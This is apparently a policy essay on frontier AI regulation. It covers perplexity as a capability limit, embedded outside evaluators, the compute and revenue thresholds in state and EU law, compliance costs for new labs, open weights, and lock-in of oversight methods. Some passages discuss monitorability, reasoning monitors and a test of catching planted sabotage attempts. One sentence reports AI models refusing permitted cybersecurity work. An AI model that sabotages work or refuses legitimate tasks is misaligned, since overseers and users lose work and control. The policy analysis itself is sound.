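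This kind of demonstration is often called a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The lab writes the argument and someone else checks it for flaws. This lets developers choose their own methods, and OpenAI says in its November post that shared standards must accommodate different technical approaches. That counts in OpenAI's favour, though in practice developers' freedom depends on which arguments the reviewers accept.

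For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave developing a successor to today's reasoning monitors as an example of a suitable milestone. OpenAI doesn't have that successor yet, so a standard that required one would hold OpenAI back too, although the lab that had put the most work into monitoring would probably meet the standard first.

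### Perplexity as a measure of capability

To set a limit on capability, a regulator has to measure it. Pachocki proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

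log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A model that gave equal probability to four possible tokens at each step would get the same score. A better model gives higher probabilities to the tokens in the text and gets a lower score.

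The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since gone below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to choosing among 2.1. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not go below it until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a stated milestone. PYMNTS points out in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he named neither the limit nor a date.

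Of the proposals, the one on perplexity most closely matches what its lab already does. Pachocki calls perplexity the primary way OpenAI has measured progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and says that this has hardly changed over the years. But any developer that pretrains a model has a version of this measure, because pretraining consists of adjusting the model to lower it. Reporting it would take almost no extra work, so it would be about the lightest duty a rule could place on new entrants.

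One lab's log-perplexity is hard to compare with another's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If the first model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 80, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 1.25. The second model looks worse only because its tokens are longer, so a lab could stay clear of a limit by choosing longer tokens.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens, which partly solves the problem. If the passage in the example is 400 bytes long, both models score 0.36 bits per byte.

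The choice of test text matters too. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, and Pachocki concedes that such code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had trained on different material. Under a cap, the model that predicts best reaches the limit first, so developers would have more reason to choose a text their models predict badly than one they predict well.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect some of the largest recent advances. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress that reasoning models made over those years. It would restrict labs that improve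 their models through better pretraining, but not those that improve them through later stages. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and a standard would need those evaluations too.

Outsiders can't check the published scores because they have neither the code nor the models. Microsoft is the exception, because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use the test set. It reported 0.819 for the base version of its MAI-2, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Suleyman called this access a special case, and few entrants could expect the same from a competitor.

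A public body could test every developer's model on a secret set of texts. It could test open-weight models without permission. For a closed model, it would need the lab's permission to test the pretrained version, because later training changes the model's predictions, or someone inside the lab who could run the test. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Anthropic has not published its scores. According to Mowshowitz, it prefers tests of capability but has not named an alternative metric, and securities law may have kept it quiet in the weeks after its share sale.

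### Who would do the checking?

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

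Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing.

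Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators was new, but Anthropic had already worked with outside reviewers. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered the danger that AI might automate research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text along lines the review had anticipated. Anthropic therefore already had a working relationship with the organisation most likely to provide embedded evaluators, and would have had less to arrange than a rival that had never worked with outside reviewers.

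The labs choose their own examiners, which experts see as a threat to independence, CNA reports. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. According to one of CNA's sources, Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Even if no contract requires it, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

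Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR seems to be financially independent of Anthropic. In August it announced on its website about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it is unlikely to need a lab's fees. METR says it took no payment from labs for its earlier evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits.

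METR has other, closer ties to the labs. When it was called ARC Evals, it helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, and its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. These ties make METR likely to share the labs' assumptions about what makes a good test, and shared assumptions are hard to notice. They don't show that METR has gone easy on anyone, and almost anyone able to do this work has a history with the labs.

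Accenture's position is more awkward because it makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help clients use Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Faculty's evaluators may be scrupulous, but Accenture, their parent company, would lose money if they found Claude unsafe to deploy. Faculty therefore seems unlikely to meet a strict reading of Anthropic's own criteria.

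The best evidence that METR can embarrass a host company is its November report that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The report, based on internal data and interviews with staff, came as Anthropic prepared to sell shares and two months after Amodei had called for a slower pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. This project was separate from the embedded team, so it shows what METR is willing to publish but not yet how the new arrangement works.

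McCandlish also admitted that Anthropic "redacted a lot", which makes METR's work harder for others to check. He said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is about safety, but both apply to the same details, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a given redaction.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank doesn't select its examiners, and they report to an authority that can punish it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. In the same article,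 John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the news the best he had seen all week. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that neither lab has delivered quite the access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

### What governments have taken up

So far, the American government has adopted the labs' idea of outside evaluation without making it compulsory. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* (UA.News) describes the accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

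The Accord committed the industry's leaders to something several had not been doing. But it is voluntary, and the signatories include most of the companies it is meant to restrain. Amodei welcomed it, then argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public. Altman said that discussing perplexity could further the Accord's aims, since the labs had agreed in it to establish standards and best practices. If the signatories agree on a measure, it could enter California law through SB 53's clause on best practices.

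Illinois's SB 315 belongs with the earlier disclosure laws. Amodei lists it with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation that Anthropic helped pass. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI, too, would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted, a considerable change from a year earlier, when OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

Two California bills cover those who audit or certify AI. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits under state law. SB 813, as first proposed that year, went much further. The attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm those models caused.

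Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a similar arrangement in 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete for developers as customers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favours a version in which developers join voluntarily and gain protection from some lawsuits in return. Amodei's November position on liability rules out that bargain.

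If several licensed, competing auditors could each approve a developer's safeguards by different methods, no single lab's technique would become the only lawful one. A new developer with an unusual design could look for an auditor who understood it. The government would have to check whether auditors' judgements held up, but it would not need to know which test was best.

But auditors who compete for customers may do so by being lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of the measurements. False reports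 of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less.

The AI industry could copy the method of payment fairly easily, with labs contributing to a fund that a public agency controls. Repeating the measurements would require access to the same models, and the agency could make that access a condition of the licence. Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of qualified auditors, and at present only METR has the top tier of access at Anthropic. It would also send the same auditors from one lab to the next, and Anthropic already withholds its models' design from evaluators because they may work for other companies. That caution has some basis. METR disclosed this year that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A licensing agency would have to set security rules for auditors before it could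 reasonably order a lab to admit an auditor the lab had not chosen.

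## What would these standards cost a new entrant?

Opponents of AI safety rules often argue that only established labs can afford to comply. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a response to Amodei's September essay, predicts that onerous regulations "will strangle new companies in the cradle". R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that such rules tend to impose disproportionate costs on small firms and newcomers. Neither estimates those costs. The labs reply that the rules do not burden newcomers. Anthropic, for example, praised SB 53 for exempting start-ups and smaller companies when it endorsed the bill.

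A small company that makes a tutoring app, a new lab with $2 billion from investors, and a developer that gives away its model's weights have very different costs, and the law treats them differently too. Both sides of the debate still talk about entrants as if they were all alike.

### Which rules apply to whom?

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. This count is called training compute, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. By that rule, a model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the American threshold.

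Almost every small firm is therefore exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law. A start-up that adapts a huge open-weight model also seems to be exempt in both states, because the definition covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

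A new frontier lab will eventually pass 10^26 operations, but the main duties, including the safety framework, apply only if its revenue in the previous calendar year was above $500 million. Below that threshold, the text of SB 53 in AGORA requires very little. With each new model, the lab must publish its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's requirements for such a lab are similar, and the fines in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, apply only to large developers.

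The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the lab or are controlled by the same owner. A new lab owned by a carmaker would therefore be a large developer as soon as it trained a big enough model, even if the lab had never sold anything.

Both states made their tests more lenient as the bills progressed. California's September 2025 amendments raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). New York's original act treated a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. That test could have covered a well-funded lab before it had any customers. New York's amendments replaced it with California's revenue test, Morrison Foerster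 notes.

Some trade associations that represent incumbents opposed exempting small developers. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association unsuccessfully urged California's legislators to make SB 53 "focus on model risk, not developer size", citing DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. Their position fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but the governor's working group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size, for the same reason, so the associations may have objected on the merits.

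The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the AI Act has no revenue test. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which triggers the heavier safety duties. A provider can contest the label but must still meet those duties if the Commission disagrees, according to the law firm Steptoe. The provider may also have to notify the Commission before training is complete, because it plans its use of computing power in advance. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market are exempt from these obligations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Update*.

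The European Commission's text states that "simplified ways of compliance" with the Code of Practice should be possible for smaller companies that sign it, where proportionate, and that these companies may be exempt from some reporting. This also applies to small mid-caps, which have slightly outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business. That definition covers companies with fewer than 250 employees and annual sales of up to €50 million, however much cash they hold, provided that no larger company owns a big share of them. A lab with 100 researchers and $2 billion from investors might therefore count as a small or medium-sized business. The Code doesn't specify how much simpler its duties would then be.

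| Entrant | SB 53 and RAISE | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Small firm far from the frontier | Exempt below 10^26 operations | Documentation and copyright duties if it offers a general-purpose model |
| New frontier lab with little revenue | Short report on each model, incident reports | Full safety duties above 10^25 operations, perhaps simplified |
| Open-weight developer | Same tests as for closed models | Fewer documentation duties below 10^25 operations, no exemption from safety duties above it |

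At these thresholds, safety rules do not stifle most start-ups or, for now, a new frontier lab in the United States. The concern is stronger in Europe, where a new frontier lab could have to do most of what OpenAI does.

### What do the published estimates cover?

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the final Code of Practice costs a developer. The California Legislature's analysis estimates only the state's costs, including low millions of dollars a year for the office that receives incident reports and possibly hundreds of thousands for the department that reviews the definitions. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that California's justice department has asked for $4.3 million to carry out new mandates, including SB 53.

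New York splits the cost of running its AI office among large developers in "pro rata shares", but the provision doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Equal fees would take the largest share of revenue from a developer that had just crossed the revenue threshold, while fees based on revenue would leave the largest labs paying most of the cost. If the office cost $5 million a year and there were five large developers, they would pay an average of $1 million each under either method.

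A stricter scheme would cost more to run. Under a proposed California ballot measure, the state would register AI companies, evaluate planned increases in capability and certify independent evaluators. The California Attorney General's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* puts the state's costs at tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid from fees, assessments and penalties, but doesn't estimate what companies would spend on compliance.

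The best figures for developers come from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models, priced an article in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed:

- five extra staff working on internal evaluations for three months, at San Francisco salaries, for about €362,500;
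- outside evaluations for about €101,000, including a second round because the model failed the first;
- documentation and a quality-management system for €360,000.

The total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total rises to about €1.41 million but is only 0.07% of the investment.

The Future Society concluded that these costs are negligible, but by its figures they are also mostly fixed. Between the smallest model and the largest, the investment grows about 33-fold and the cost of compliance only 72%. As a share of investment, compliance therefore costs the smaller developer about 19 times as much. Critics of safety rules complain about this pattern, although even the smaller developer's share, 1.34%, is unlikely to stop anyone from building a model.

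The estimate leaves out costs that matter most to an entrant. It counts the five evaluators as an addition to the testing teams that "all of the companies affected have already established", but a new lab would have to build such a team. It also excludes the costs of protecting the model weights and of any delay to a release. Non-profits and academics did most outside evaluations, so there was no real market price for them, and The Future Society used expert opinion and costs in other regulated industries instead.

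EU officials made a similar assumption in an earlier dispute over AI used in high-risk areas such as hiring. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that a cost estimate by Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation included a quality-management system, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff left it out because, they said, most companies making AI systems already had one. That may have been fair for an average company, but Mueller's figure is more relevant to a newcomer without such a system.

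### A worked example

The Future Society estimates that compliance for a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $1.5 million, at the exchange rate of late 2023. A lab that trains one such model a year would pay that amount annually. OpenAI, an incumbent, reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, an entrant founded that year by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its first funding round.

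The Future Society's figure of almost €2 billion for a training run of 10^26 operations includes buying all the chips, which the developer can use again. Renting chips at $2 an hour each would cost around $140 million. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours.

The table includes two other possible costs. Six evaluators, the number METR has inside Anthropic, would cost about $2.8 million a year at the highest salary in The Future Society's estimate. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

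| Annual cost | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Share of the new lab's funding | Share of one rented training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million, draft EU rules | 0.01% | 0.08% | 1% |
| $2.8 million, six evaluators | 0.02% | 0.14% | 2% |
| $200 million, Anthropic's plan | 1.5% | 10% | 143% |

The new lab's funding has to last, which makes compliance a heavier burden. If $2 billion pays for two years, each year's compliance costs take up twice as large a share of that year's budget as they do of the full $2 billion. Even so, the costs in the first two rows are small for a lab that can afford to train a frontier model.

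The spending in the third row would be a serious barrier, but no law requires anything like it. The American Conservative describes the Accenture deal as Anthropic paying a contractor $1 billion. Anthropic describes both companies investing in the capacity to do evaluations, and Accenture can work for other developers under the deal. So $200 million a year isn't the price of auditing one lab, but it does show how expensive embedded evaluation could become if regulators treated Anthropic's spending as the standard.

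Who pays for evaluators could matter more to an entrant than how many there are. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly for now but wants pooled or government money in the long run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. If labs paid into a pool in proportion to revenue, a new lab would get its evaluators almost free, but if they all paid equal amounts, it would help pay for OpenAI's evaluators.

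Delay could easily cost more than the paperwork. A lab that spends $2 billion in two years spends about $83 million a month. If a review delayed its first product by a month, the lab would spend that much, more than fifty times the estimated $1.5 million, while waiting for revenue. Its staff would keep working, so not all of that money would be wasted. But an incumbent facing the same delay would still have income from its older models. None of the published estimates includes the cost of delay, and the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would make the delay longer.

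### What if anyone can download the model?

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor users, ban them or switch off their copies, which users can retrain to remove the safeguards. So duties to monitor users, withdraw a dangerous model or prevent theft of its weights make sense only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

SB 53 mostly avoids this problem, even though it has no exemption for open weights and counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. Its requirement that developers describe how they secure their weights covers only "unreleased" ones, so it doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the incident is discovered, so developers don't have to watch every user. Developers also choose their own mitigations.

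The trade associations wanted SB 53 to state that a developer isn't responsible for versions of its model that unrelated parties have substantially changed. The Act has no such general rule, though it excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. An open-weight developer has more reason than a closed lab to worry about the missing rule, since it can't control or even count the modified versions.

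New York's law also lacks an exemption for open weights. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, and Empire AI, a public research consortium. The law applies to frontier models that operate even partly in New York, and doesn't specify who must operate them. Anyone in the state can download and run an open-weight model, so a large foreign developer might fall under the law without doing business there, although New York would struggle to collect a fine.

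The EU is more generous to open-weight developers until their models count as a systemic risk, and then much stricter. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Act exempts many models under free and open-source licences from the transparency duties, but not from the copyright duties. Once a model counts as a systemic risk, the exemption ends, and the provider must assess the model throughout its life and keep monitoring it after release. The Act also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An open-weight developer could remove the model from its own website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

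The Code's security duties end once a model's weights are public, and don't apply at all to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. Entrants still catching up with the best open model can therefore skip some of the most expensive security. The Code also recognises other methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. For example, an open-weight developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, or retrain the model before release to find out what it can do without safeguards. How much the Code costs open-weight developers will depend on whether officials accept these methods in place of monitoring users.

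An entrant may find it harder than an incumbent to avoid outside evaluation. The Code waives this requirement if a company can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. An incumbent can compare a new model with its own previous one. An entrant releasing its first model would have to compare it with another company's, and would know too little about a closed model to make the comparison convincing.

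Regulators have good reason to ask for more proof before a developer releases open weights, because nobody can take back a published model that turns out to be able to help someone build a weapon. Stricter treatment of open weights is therefore not necessarily an attempt to exclude competitors. But the risk justifies a strict test of the model's danger rather than a rule that every developer must monitor its users, which would also ban harmless open models.

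Losing those models would also harm safety. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open model GLM to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents because Anthropic's models refused to help with such cybersecurity work. The article also raises the possibility that open models are the real target of Amodei's proposals, but offers no evidence for this.

### Evidence from privacy law and payrolls

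Nobody has measured how frontier AI rules affect entry, so the closest evidence comes from other laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful comparison because it also regulates digital companies and imposes large fixed costs on them.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. Overall use and concentration returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the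 category that regulators watched most closely.

Customers chose to drop small suppliers, perhaps because they trusted a large company's compliance more. The same could happen to a new AI lab even where the law exempts it. A bank choosing between two models may ask to see each developer's safety framework, and a lab exempt from writing one will have nothing to show. The percentages probably don't apply to AI, because replacing the model inside a product takes more work than removing an advertising tool from a web page.

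The effect on phone apps seems to have been much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to exit the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how consumers choose apps and developers enter the market, it estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

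Those results suggest that a fixed cost can drive out people with very small budgets. A hobbyist whose app earns $200 a year may delete it rather than read a privacy law, but a lab that spends $140 million on a training run won't give up over a report that costs $1.5 million. The study is relevant mainly to small developers, whom the American frontier laws exempt. The exits came soon after the law took effect, but a comparison over time can't fully separate the law's effect from that of other changes in the app market.

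Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic measured compliance more broadly in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023). They combined records of jobs at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate the share of payroll spent on following government rules. The share averaged 1.34%. It was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at smaller and larger ones.

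The smallest workplaces don't spend the highest share of wages on compliance, as they would if all compliance costs were fixed and applied to everyone. One likely reason is that many rules exempt small businesses. The burden may then be heaviest for companies that have outgrown the exemptions but don't yet have the scale of the largest firms. An AI lab that has just crossed a threshold would be in that position. However, the study counts only wages, and a frontier lab spends so much on computing power that its payroll is a poor measure of its size.

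### What happens at the threshold, and when it goes out of date?

A lab that crosses California's revenue threshold gets some notice, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If its revenue passed $500 million in October 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028. It would then have to meet every SB 53 requirement that applies to OpenAI or Anthropic.

At The Future Society's estimate, these duties would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.3% of that revenue. Even if they cost $10 million, that would be 2%, too little to make a growing company turn away customers. A law that required a lab to match Anthropic's $200 million a year would take 40% of the same revenue, and a lab might well try to stay small or sell itself to an incumbent. The exemption therefore matters more when the duties on larger companies are stricter.

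Crossing the EU's threshold could be harder on a small lab. On the same assumptions as before, renting the chips for 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for a model of that size is roughly $1.1 million, or almost 8% of the rental cost. Its own percentage was 0.42%, because it compared compliance costs with the full purchase price of the hardware plus a year's wages.

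A compute threshold also gets out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold each year. If it grows fourfold, the largest models will use 64 times as much after three years. A developer that just reaches a three-year-old threshold would then use less than 2% as much computing power as the leader, but its model would still legally count as a frontier model. As chips get cheaper, more small companies will reach the threshold.

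The revenue threshold in the American laws limits the harm, because the extra companies would have only the basic duties, including the short report, until they reached $500 million in sales. In the EU, they would face the full safety duties unless officials simplified them. Developers near the compute threshold may also find it hard to tell whether they have crossed it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU* describes two ways to estimate training compute, from the hardware or from the size of the model, and finds that complex designs make the estimate difficult.

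Raising the threshold would spare these companies, but could leave dangerous models outside the rules. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in 2028 could be more capable than one trained with more in 2025. Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might fall below it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Commission also accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

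The EU can correct its threshold faster than California can. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust who counted as a developer, but the final amendments replaced this with an annual review. From January 2027, the Department of Technology recommends changes and the Legislature decides whether to pass them.

That review could also end the new lab's exemption. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether the definition of a large developer still fits "well-resourced" ones, and a lab with $2 billion from investors is well resourced even if it has no customers. In the Act's findings, legislators wrote that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that another law may then be needed. A test based on research spending, like the one in Anthropic's June framework, would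 cover well-funded labs that have no customers. They could easily pay for what SB 53 now requires, but they would also be subject to any duties the legislature added later.

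## Could a standard lock in one oversight method?

An outdated oversight method is harder to spot than an outdated compute threshold, which is a number written into the law. The method may keep working while a better one is used too little for anyone to learn that it is better. Economists began to explain in the 1980s how a whole industry can get stuck this way, and they have argued since then about how often it happens.

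### Why people stay with a worse method

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) is about the standard English keyboard layout, which typewriter makers settled on in the nineteenth century. Typists' skills had to match the machines, every new QWERTY typist gave offices another reason to buy QWERTY machines, and retraining was expensive. David argued that these conditions kept QWERTY in place even though August Dvorak's layout, from the 1930s, was faster.

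W. Brian Arthur generalised the idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, so an early lead can decide the outcome. Suppose ten AI developers choose in turn between two oversight methods. Method A is worth 10 points to its first user, and each earlier user adds 1 point because later users have more tools, trained staff and published results. Method B starts at 4 points but gains 3 for each earlier user.

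The first developer picks method A, which is worth 10 points, while B is worth 4. The second would get 11 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody has used B yet. The tenth would get 19 from A and 4 from B. If everyone had picked B, the tenth would have got 31, and the group's total would have been 175 points instead of 145. Each developer chose the method worth more to it at the time, and none can fix the result by switching alone.

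A regulator can change the first choice. If A starts at 10 points for a developer and a new method starts at 14, official acceptance worth another 5 points will put A ahead, at 15.

The ten developers could agree to change together, but Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) why they might not. If all firms prefer the new technology and know that the others do, they switch. If they are unsure what the others prefer, each may wait for another to switch first, because a firm that switches alone loses the benefits of compatibility. Talking to each other helps if the firms want the same thing, but it can make the problem worse if they don't.

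Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think proven cases of harmful lock-in are rare. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard. Much of it came from a wartime US Navy study that they found badly designed. Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in it. A 1956 government study found that retraining typists wasn't worth the cost. They later argued that an inferior outcome is a real error only if people could have known about the better option at the time and acted on it. They also pointed out that anyone who owns a much better technology can profit by paying people to switch.

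That last argument is much weaker when the law specifies the method. An inventor can give away typing lessons to get people to switch to a better keyboard, but labs can't replace a legally required safety test with a better one until the regulator changes the requirement. Officials have a reason to keep the old method, because they are more likely to be blamed when a new method fails than when one that everybody used does.

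Old methods do survive in law. In the early 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) turned many private standards into regulations. Its rule on flammable liquids is still based largely on a 1969 code from the NFPA, the organisation in the plastic-conduit case, though the NFPA has revised that code many times since. Dickinson calls this problem ossification. Making a rule takes so many procedural steps that agencies avoid updating existing rules and rely instead on informal guidance, which gets less public scrutiny. He fears that lawmakers who regulate AI early will put answers into law while the questions are still unsettled.

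A standard could lock in one oversight method because evaluators learn particular tools, results from the same test are easy to compare, and regulators get used to one kind of evidence. But labs can usually adopt a new method without giving up the old one. For example, a lab can read a model's reasoning, inspect its internal workings and test its capabilities in the same week. Lock-in is more likely if money for oversight is short, or if a method requires developers to build the model in a particular way.

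### Techniques, results and processes

A rule can name a technique, such as reading a model's written reasoning. It can require a result, such as catching 90 out of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. Or it can require a process, such as assessing risks, writing down how the company controls them and reviewing that document every year.

A standard that names a technique locks in the most, because developers must keep both the technique and any model design it depends on. A standard that requires a result leaves the technique open but locks in the measure, and developers may then improve their score without improving safety. Such a standard can also favour one technique in practice. For example, American regulators base many water-pollution limits on what a reference technology can achieve. Factories may meet the limits any way they like, but installing that technology is the safest way to satisfy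 an inspector.

A process rule leaves both the technique and the measure open, but it can freeze the list of steps and the assumptions behind them, such as the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when it crosses a capability threshold. A company can also follow the process faithfully while using poor methods. METR (2025) published a template for a compliance framework that any developer may copy, with example language and blank sections. METR warned that it did not consider the template state of the art or think that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. It also said it would not recommend this document if the law didn't require one. The template makes compliance cheaper for entrants, but it also shows that a process rule can lead companies to produce a document that even its drafters consider inadequate.

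Current texts mostly require processes.

| Text | Main type of rule | Room for other methods | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Process, with some results and named techniques | Recognises alternatives with equal or better outcomes | AI Office to encourage review and adaptation |
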